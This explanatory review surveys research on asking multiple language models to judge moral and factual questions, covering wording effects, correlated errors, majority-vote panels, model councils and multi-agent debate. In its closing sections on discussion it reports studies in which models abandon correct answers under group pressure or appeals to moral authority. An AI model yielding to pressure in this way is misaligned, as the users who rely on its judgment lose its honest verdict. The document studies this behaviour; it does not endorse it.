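Averaging over different wordings can also make a model look more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. If a model ranks these categories, its choices should be transitive. For example, if it picks harm as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should also pick harm as worse than disloyalty.

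Each model compared every pair of categories in six groups of examples, from more to less severe. The researchers presented each group in two orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling noise for a vote to remove.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking. Only 13 sets passed a second test, which allows a model to switch between several rankings but requires its probabilities to match some mixture of them. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the mixture test on average although none of its separate sets did. For the other three, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any separate set.

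An invented example with three acts shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that the model calls the first act worse than the second:

| Order of presentation | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Reversed | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 55% |

In the original order, the model usually calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its choices form a circle. In the reversed order, the circle runs the other way. The average ranks A as worst, then B, then C, although the model followed that ranking in neither order. Wasson and colleagues point out that an average of several sets of choices can pass the mixture test even when every set fails it, but can't fail when every set passes.

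Some of the differences between the 12 sets may be reasonable, because the severity of the examples varied. The effect of order is harder to defend. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in reverse changed the model's ranking or where its choices failed to form a consistent ranking. Averaging over both orders is still a sensible way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, but it doesn't establish that the model has a stable ranking.

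### Twenty calls on one wording or on twenty

A developer who can afford 20 calls could send the same question 20 times or word it 20 different ways. In a balanced set of wordings, ten ask whether the model approves of a course of action and ten ask whether it opposes it. Five wordings in each group put "yes" before "no". Before counting, the developer must translate every answer into "for" or "against" the action, because "no" is a vote against it in the first group and a vote for it in the second.

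Huang's formula for Haiku 4.5 gives the following chances for the two dilemmas, assuming that other differences between the wordings cancel out:

| How the developer spends 20 calls | Assisted suicide (stance 0.20) | Rwanda (stance −0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| One "approve" wording | For 6%, tie 8%, against 86% | Against more than 99.9% |
| One "oppose" wording | For more than 99.9% | For 2%, tie 4%, against 94% |
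| Ten "approve" and ten "oppose" wordings | For 78%, tie 12%, against 10% | Against more than 99.9% |

On assisted suicide, the balanced vote matches Haiku's stance 78% of the time, compared with 6% for the "approve" wording. The "oppose" wording matches it even more often, but only because its bias is in the same direction as the stance. In a dilemma with a stance of −0.20, the "oppose" wording would give the wrong side 86% of the time. A developer who doesn't yet know the model's stance can't tell which single wording to trust.

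On the assisted suicide dilemma, the balanced vote also gives the same result less often than either single wording, so a developer who chose the most repeatable method would choose the wrong one. Unlike a single biased wording, the balanced vote improves with more calls. With 200 calls, it would match Haiku's stance more than 99% of the time.

These percentages are only illustrative. When Huang tested the formula on Haiku's answers to ten new dilemmas, it predicted an average word effect of −0.44, close to the actual −0.49. But it predicted the effects for individual dilemmas poorly, with a correlation of only 0.20 between predicted and actual values.

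The developer should also count the votes separately for the two kinds of question. On assisted suicide, we would expect about four of the ten "approve" calls to favour it, while about eight of the ten "oppose" calls would favour it. That difference suggests that the wording is affecting the verdict, but the combined count of 12 to 8 would just look like mild support. Asking one question twenty times can't reveal the effect, because the wording never changes.

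## How independent are the errors of different models?

A developer could also use 20 calls to ask 20 different models. Another model may not have Haiku's bias toward the word "no", so its vote could correct errors that no number of Haiku samples would remove. How much this helps depends on whether different models make errors on different questions. Researchers have mostly measured this on questions with an answer key, such as those in exams, language tests, mathematics and law.

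### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the results of two public leaderboards that give models the same multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

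On the larger leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, run by Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Nearly every pair agreed more often than random choice would produce.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. Two people who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones, and the study has no human comparison. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the predicted figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company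 added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared network design added 8.

A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one is apparently a version of the other that can also read images. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

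They also tested a task without an answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are. For each pair, every model is compared with the same human rating, so an odd human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', independent models would show a correlation of 0.5.

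*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, all three models have large errors, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned independently.

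### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option when each answers according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models that are as accurate as these two and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

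Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If they actually choose the same option 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. With two options and two equally accurate models that always give a definite answer, CAPA equals the error correlation *r*.

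Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On two collections of difficult questions, the more accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

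This similarity affects how models grade each other, because a judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. Nine models judged written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

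Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In 12 pairings, researchers trained a larger model on labels from a smaller one already trained on the task. The larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, above the smaller model's 79.2%. Improvement tended to be greater on tasks where the two models had differed more at the start, and its correlation with similarity was −0.85. This correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, so similarity explains much less of the improvement than the first figure suggests.

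### Nine models and a hundred people

Kohli made the most direct comparison with human voters. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets and asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a one-word answer to each item at temperature 0. In two of the datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label is the reference verdict.

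| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Best member | Prediction for independent voters | Effective votes, nine models | Effective votes, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the three datasets, the panel scored 22, 14 and 8 percentage points lower than independent voters with the same error patterns would have. It matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other two.

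People were clearly more independent than models. The difference in group size hardly matters, since nine people would still count as about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes. But the comparison favours people because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing labels from the same 100 people who had set the reference verdict. A large enough human panel is therefore right by definition, while a model panel of any size can be wrong.

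On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent votes, so ambiguous items don't explain the result. Part of the explanation seems to be a shared tendency to answer "contradiction". That label made up half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models missed, although it was correct for only a sixth of the full set.

Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

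An extra voter could lower the panel's accuracy, which was 1.3 points higher without Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's errors correlated with Claude's (0.60) and GPT-4o's (0.52), so it often voted for a wrong answer that another model had also chosen.

### The average member and the best member

A panel can look more or less useful depending on what we compare it with. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. Kohli expects panels to beat the average judge because voting cancels out the quirks of individual models.

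A test of Colombian law shows a larger difference. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The average model was right on 74.6% of them, the majority vote on 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The vote would rank fifth among the models, behind Gemini, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2.

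At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues say the vote failed to pick the correct answer because the models shared errors. They report that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always agrees with itself.

Unequal ability also matters, because eleven weaker models can outvote four stronger ones, but it can't explain the result alone. Fifteen independent models with these accuracies would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, even if all their errors fell on the same wrong option. The weaker models lower the panel's accuracy because they tend to be wrong together.

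Other tests also found that voting gained little or nothing over the best member. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions was right 88.0% of the time and cost ten times as much as the best model alone, which was right 88.3% of the time. The best committee of any size reached 89.4%, but nobody could have picked it without the answer key. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model panels graded solutions correctly 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Chen tested all 455 three-model panels that 15 models can form. On average, a panel's vote was 2 points less accurate than its best member on an easier mix of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder set.

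Sometimes the majority is wrong even though at least one model has the right answer. On 94.8% of mathematics problems, at least one of the 67 models in Chen's larger pool was right, while the best single model was right on 83.6%. A perfect method of choosing among the models' answers could have beaten the best model by 11 points on these problems and by 15 points on multiple-choice science questions. A majority vote can't achieve most of this gain, because a model that is right when most others are wrong loses the vote.

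Panels of different models do better than one model asked repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared a panel of four models from different companies with repeated samples from one of them, Qwen3-235B. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the panel was right on 70% with one answer per model, while the single model was right on 43% with 32 samples. When Liu held the number and accuracy of the voters fixed, different models still had an advantage of 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, though that is only about four or five problems.

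In Liu's tests, the correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy did better than three samples from the best one, but only by 2.7 points on average.

Liu's largest gains, like those of self-consistency, came in mathematics. When selecting from twelve answers by the same model, the panel beat self-consistency by 20 points on the 2024 AIME problems. On four-option science questions it led by only 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Liu acknowledges that a panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability, but argues that developers rarely know in advance which member is strongest.

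In the Colombian test, developers could have made a good guess about which models would beat the vote, since the four that did were among the most capable on the list. In Kohli's test they probably couldn't have, because the best model on MNLI was the fairly small Qwen3-32B, ahead of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and the best on SNLI was Claude. Where the reference verdict is what most people say, general ability may be a poor guide to which model will match it. A developer who can't tell in advance which model will do best has to compare the panel with a typical member, and voting helps by that standard.

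### Why do different models make the same mistakes?

If the main causes were specific to each company, models from the same family would share far more errors than models from different families. The difference is usually small:

| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier mix of questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
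| Chen, harder set | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Liu, mostly mathematics and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Kohli's three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a larger difference between same-family and different-family pairs among 15 open-weight models. The study trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate matters about as much as the correlation, so two accurate models from the same family can be a safer pair than two less accurate models from different families.

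Most shared errors must therefore come from something common to the whole industry, or from the tests. Shared training text is an obvious candidate, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models repeat factual errors found in it. Liu examined science questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer, and found that the models had typically applied the same convention, such as using the default textbook unit for a quantity.

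Similar tuning could also make models more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers with the same meaning. An untuned Qwen3 model gave about nine different answers per question, while the tuned version gave fewer than four. But tuned models from Meta and Mistral still gave seven or eight, so the effect depends heavily on how the developer tunes the model.

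Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the tendency towards similar answers begins before tuning. In their experiments, tuning could reveal or amplify this tendency but couldn't create it, and prompting alone could make untuned models give similar answers. Tuning can also remove shared errors; *Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits it with reducing common misconceptions. Both studies of variety examined what models write, not whether they make the same mistakes, so the studies are only indirect evidence about votes.

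Models may also resemble each other because developers train them on other models' outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* found little variety among 38 models from 20 providers and suggests this practice as a possible cause, along with shared data and similar training methods. Training on another model's outputs could explain why the Google and Writer models are nearly identical, but so could an unannounced licence to use the same model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude the effects of such training, but developers can also train on other companies' outputs.

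Some apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two models err independently, each is truly right on 90% of two-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on 5% of them. Both models then disagree with the key on 5% of questions, compared with the 2% we would expect from their measured error rates if those errors were independent. Their measured errors have a correlation of 0.25, although their true errors are independent. If each model were right 70% of the time, the same faulty key would produce a correlation of 0.03.

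Faulty labels therefore make models look alike, especially accurate ones, which could explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. One of their two sources of questions was MMLU-Pro, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports errors in its answer key, as well as questions with no single best answer. The Colombian test had similar problems despite expert review. All 15 models missed the same five questions. One depended on a document the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

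But labels can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli's models made the same mistakes even where at least 80 of 100 people agreed on the answer. No one knows how much each of the other causes contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper type of automated grader erred on the same cases. It listed several possible reasons but concluded that its data couldn't separate them. To separate them, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect, such as their text or their tuning.

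### From exams to moral questions

The causes of shared error probably apply at least as strongly to moral questions. Training text contains far more about what people commonly approve of than about units in chemistry. Developers also fine-tune models on how to answer sensitive questions, and Cheung and colleagues traced the preference for inaction to fine-tuning.

Kohli's two-option tests are a better guide to a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" than Liu's mathematics problems. Nine models counted as 2.5 independent votes on AlphaNLI and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On both tests, the panel was between two and three percentage points less accurate than its best member.

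Hiring is closer to moral judgment in another respect, because it involves weighing considerations that don't settle the answer. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when the firms used models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the result doesn't prove that the models were wrong, but it suggests that asking 20 models is very different from getting 20 independent opinions.

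The measured correlations carry over less well, because answer keys for moral questions are much less reliable. If a fifth of the reference verdicts were wrong, two independent models that were truly right 90% of the time would appear to have an error correlation of 0.53, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shared bias. Conversely, if the people who wrote the key have the same prejudice as the models, the models' shared errors count as correct answers and don't appear in the correlation.

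One of the five questions that all 15 models missed in the Colombian test asked when the criminal law begins to protect life. The researchers attributed this result to contested doctrine. It is a shared error according to the test's answer key, but someone who rejects that doctrine could count it as 15 correct answers.

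## What happens when several models judge moral questions together?

No published study appears to report how strongly different models' errors are correlated on moral questions, but we can estimate the correlation from a study of how often models agree with people and with each other. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 500 short items with two options each, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. The reference verdict for each item was the majority view of three people from a group of five with broadly similar Central European backgrounds.

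The models matched the reference verdict on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of the items, which came from ETHICS, the collection on which Kim and Flanigan's models did no better than chance. The two studies used different labels and different selections of items, but the contrast makes it more likely that Kim and Flanigan's result reflected the format of their test.

On average, pairs of the three models agreed on 91.2% of items. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 80%. The extra agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.56. When one model departed from the human majority, each of the others did too about 61% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if their errors were independent.

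These figures also limit how accurate a majority vote could be. On a two-option question, three models either all agree or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three pairs disagree. Since the average pair disagreed on 8.8% of items, the models must have split on 13.2%. Even if the dissenting model was wrong every time, a majority vote would match the reference verdict on only 93.0% of items, whereas three independent voters would reach 96.4%.

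Part of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key, which relies on only three people. If the key was wrong on 7.5% of items, models with independent errors could have produced all these figures. The annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, and how often the key was wrong depends on why they disagreed. If they made occasional slips on any item, their majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time, and the correlation would hardly change. If instead opinion was evenly divided on about a quarter of the items, about 12% of the reference verdicts would be wrong by chance, which is more than enough to explain the correlation.

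All three models departed from the key on at least one item where the annotators agreed. In that item, someone who sold a customer a nice truck expects the customer to recommend him to others. All three annotators called this reasonable, but all three models called it unreasonable, as did two versions of Google's smaller Gemma model.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found similar patterns without using an answer key. In it, ten leading models judged single acts and people described by two acts. The models rated some people better or worse than their ratings of the two acts predicted, and these deviations had an average correlation of 0.565 between models. This suggests that the models have similar quirks, although the deviations aren't errors and humans may share them.

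### A council of ten models

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, scored a panel against the range of human opinion instead of a single correct answer. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model retell them without the forum's jargon. For each dilemma, they calculated the share of about 32 commenters who found the behaviour acceptable, collected the same number of answers from a model, and compared the two shares. If 60% of the commenters' judgments and 85% of the model's were "acceptable", the model's error was 0.25.

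The researchers formed the council by spreading the answers over ten models and pooling them. The council's result differed from the human split by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.23 for the best single model, OpenAI's o1, and 0.29 for the average model. At temperature 0, the council and o1 both differed from the human split by 0.29.

Mathematically, the council's pooled share can't be further from the human share than the ten models' shares are on average, and it is closer whenever some models are too lenient and others too harsh. If all ten had always missed in the same direction, the council would have missed by 0.29, the same as the average model. Instead, about a quarter of that error cancelled out, and the rest was shared.

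The council pooled its answers instead of taking a majority vote, so its score is weak evidence of how often a vote would be right. The dilemmas were spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity. Even a majority vote that always sided with most of the commenters would score worse than the council. It would miss the split by about 0.25 on average, because it reports 100% where the true share may be 60%. Declaring every dilemma an even split would also miss by about 0.25, so the council did only slightly better than a rule that ignores the dilemmas.

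The council was most accurate where nearly all commenters agreed. Where they were almost evenly divided, its error was about 0.3, and even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A majority vote would turn this leaning into a definite answer on the questions where commenters were most divided.

Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations, using a list of 60. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. The human explanations came from more than 50,000 comments, so we would expect them to vary more than any one person's. But developers use a panel partly to get that kind of variety, and these ten models from six families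 didn't provide it.

When the researchers told models which values to consider, taken from comments on similar topics, the average miss fell to 0.08. This suggests that the narrow range of values contributed to the gap. However, the values came from the same body of comments that the researchers used to score the models, which weakens this evidence.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) relied even less on human data. It merged several models' scores on 42,501 Reddit dilemmas into a collective opinion, but compared that opinion with human annotations only in a preliminary study.

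### The same outlook across companies and languages

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums. In one, a woman must choose between moving to a city for fulfilment and staying in a small town for stability. On every forum, all three models preferred exploration and growth to kindness and connection. Chen and colleagues worry that advice from such models could make people's values more alike. They didn't compare the models' choices with people's, so we don't know whether people would lean the same way.

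Models from different companies can be unanimous even when most people disagree with them. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from six companies 27 variants of the trolley problem and compared their answers with millions of votes on a public website. In one variant, you can save five people only by sacrificing yourself. Of nearly 14 million voters, 62% refused, but every model accepted. The models' verdict counts as an error if the website's majority defines the correct answer. A realist might reply that the models are right and the voters selfish, although the models have no lives to sacrifice.

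The models also share some omissions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that only people raised about a dilemma with those that only a model raised. For every model, the considerations only people raised were more often about consequences, harm and benefit, while those only the model raised were more often about practical wisdom and how to frame the problem. The researchers chose dilemmas where people had raised many points that models missed, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't explain why every model differed from people in the same way.

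Machidon and colleagues found that the three models they tested gave more similar reasons than people did. In judgments of everyday acts, the moral principles two models listed overlapped by 69% on average, compared with 42% for two annotators and 35% for a model and an annotator. In one item, someone refuses to pay a toll in cash because he stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, so a count of verdicts would show only agreement, but two of the three annotators called the excuse irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

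The language of a question affects a model's verdicts more than its style of reasoning. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. On one set of dilemmas, with reference verdicts from speakers of each language, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. In the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, utilitarian arguments were the most common kind in five of the languages, and arguments from duty were the most common in Hindi. A developer could therefore get more varied votes by asking the question in several languages, but many of the extra votes would come from much less competent voters.

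Models also have trouble with some of the same topics. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers with international surveys and found that several made large errors on political violence, suicide and stealing. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) reported that models understate moral differences between countries, but they tested only very small models, such as GPT-2, so their result is mainly of historical interest.

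### Where models disagree

Models agree much less on contested dilemmas. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 Reddit posts and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose among five verdicts, such as "everyone is at fault". The last column of this table shows how often two models would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

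| Models | Same verdict before any discussion | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66% | 47% |
| GPT and Gemini | 54% | 45% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53% | 36% |

GPT cleared the narrator in about 80% of cases and blamed the narrator alone in about 4%, while Gemini blamed the narrator alone in about a third. On a panel, these three models would therefore often disagree.

Some of this disagreement arises because a model's own verdicts are unstable. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave Gemini the same dilemmas without telling it that a debate would follow, its verdict matched its earlier one only 54% of the time, about as often as it agreed with GPT. The researchers assumed no correct answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the differences would help a majority to be right.

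Companies' models also differ in which moral concerns they emphasise. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between companies in the weight their models gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six concerns in the theory it used. It also found that, within every company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Choosing the strongest model from each company might therefore produce a varied panel whose moral emphasis is less like the public's.

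### Five models decide whom a car should spare

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave a panel of five models 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must harm one group or another. They scored the panel before and after discussion against the average preference of the millions of people who took the Moral Machine survey.

The researchers measured how strongly nine attributes, such as age and species, affected each decision. For species, the effect is the probability of sparing humans minus the probability of sparing animals. A model that always spares the humans has an effect of 1, and one that ignores species has an effect of 0. The figure for people is about 0.6. The score is the average gap between the models' effects and people's, so lower is better:

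| Whose decisions | Average gap from human preferences |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 0.111 |
| All five models' private votes, pooled | 0.209 |
| Each of the other four models alone | 0.277 to 0.373 |
| The group's decisions after discussion | 0.315 |

The pooled votes were closer to human judgments than four of the five individual models were, but nearly twice as far from them as Qwen. Qwen's lead came entirely from two attributes: whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians. On the other seven attributes, the pool was closer, with an average gap of about 0.09 compared with 0.12 for Qwen.

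People prefer to spare pedestrians who are crossing legally, but the reported figures imply that four of the five models preferred to spare those crossing illegally, which may be a coding error. Leaving legality out reduces the gap to 0.14 for the pooled votes and 0.23 for the decisions after discussion, so discussion still appears to make the match worse.

In the discussion, the models saw each other's votes and reasons, then spoke in random order for up to five rounds. They agreed unanimously on 364 dilemmas before the discussion and 947 after it. Their decisions also became more extreme, with the effect of species on their choices rising from about 0.6, almost exactly the human figure, to about 0.95. Todorov and colleagues conclude that discussion pushed the models towards simple rules such as "always save humans".

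Their comparison changes both whether the models discuss the question and how their votes are counted. The pooled score counts every private vote, while the later score counts only the group's final decision. A simple majority vote would also discard the minority's votes. If the models' private votes on species had been independent, a majority of the five would have spared the humans about 97% of the time, which is an effect of about 0.93. Taking a majority could therefore explain nearly all of the shift on species without any discussion. The researchers didn't score a simple majority of the private votes, so we can't separate the two causes for the other attributes.

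The group did move closer to people on two attributes, with the gap falling from 0.341 to 0.280 for age and from 0.112 to 0.005 for gender. The models had often disagreed about these attributes at the start, and Todorov and colleagues suggest that this disagreement forced them to weigh both sides.

### Copies of one model talk to each other

Discussion can change a verdict even when all the participants are the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable various acts were, from 1 to 7. Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave their final ratings privately. The study had no answer key and compared each group only with the same model working alone.

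The groups were more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of several others, as in the footbridge dilemma. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, as in the original trolley problem.

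A shift of this size can reverse a majority verdict. Suppose a model working alone calls an act acceptable 45% of the time. Raising the odds by 80% brings that to about 60%. Over many samples, the majority verdict would almost certainly be "unacceptable" when the model works alone and "acceptable" after such discussions.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people pay more attention to consequences. The explanation for models is less clear. On a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, five of the six models became significantly more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that the models, taken together, became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But no individual model became significantly more impartial, and three became significantly less so.

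Someone who believes in strict limits on harming people would call the shift a corruption, though a utilitarian might consider it an improvement. In Todorov and colleagues' study, the models also gave more weight to the number of lives at stake after discussion than before. By the study's standard this was a change for the worse, because the models already gave that number slightly more weight than people do.

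### What discussion does to a vote

Models that read each other's answers before voting no longer meet the jury theorem's independence condition, because one model's mistake can lead the others to make the same mistake. If nine models all adopt the first model's answer, the majority is no more likely to be right than that model alone.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that speaking order can matter a lot. When Claude answered first and GPT could see its verdict, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT answered first, they agreed only about 40% of the time, less often than when neither saw the other's answer. In some discussions among all three models, GPT went first and steered more than 70% of the dilemmas towards clearing the narrator, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

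Unlike a vote, a discussion lets models share their reasons. Suppose the nurse's friend had asked her to check the file, and eight of nine models miss the sentence that mentions this. A vote goes eight to one against the nurse. In a discussion, the ninth model can point to the sentence, and the others can correct themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann had this kind of benefit in mind when they argued that discussion can make hard problems easy. Experiments with people support them. Todorov and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which small groups that talked before answering did better than large crowds who answered independently.

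Models benefit in the same way only if they respond to the ninth model's reason rather than to the eight votes against it. In Todorov and colleagues' experiment, a model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote. Longer arguments were also more persuasive. Each extra 100 words multiplied the odds of a change by about five, but length is a poor measure of quality.

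*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tried to separate the influence of other models' answers from that of their arguments. One round of debate removed almost all disagreement from its panels, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the disagreement disappeared even when the models saw only each other's answers or just had a second chance to answer. Adding the arguments made little difference. An extra check that had corrected errors before the debate had no effect afterwards, because it relied on disagreement that no longer existed.

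More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from pressure. Kim and Flanigan tested GPT-4o with notes that appealed to moral authority. It abandoned answers that matched the label about 10% of the time when it replied directly, 32% when it reasoned briefly, and 56% when it could reason at any length.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on factual questions. When a unanimous group gave the wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that asked them to recall a fact without options. Telling the models to trust their own answers reduced this, but also made them reject groups that were right. In the nurse example, that instruction would help the ninth model keep its verdict but make the other eight less likely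 to accept its correction.

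## How much does agreement among models prove?

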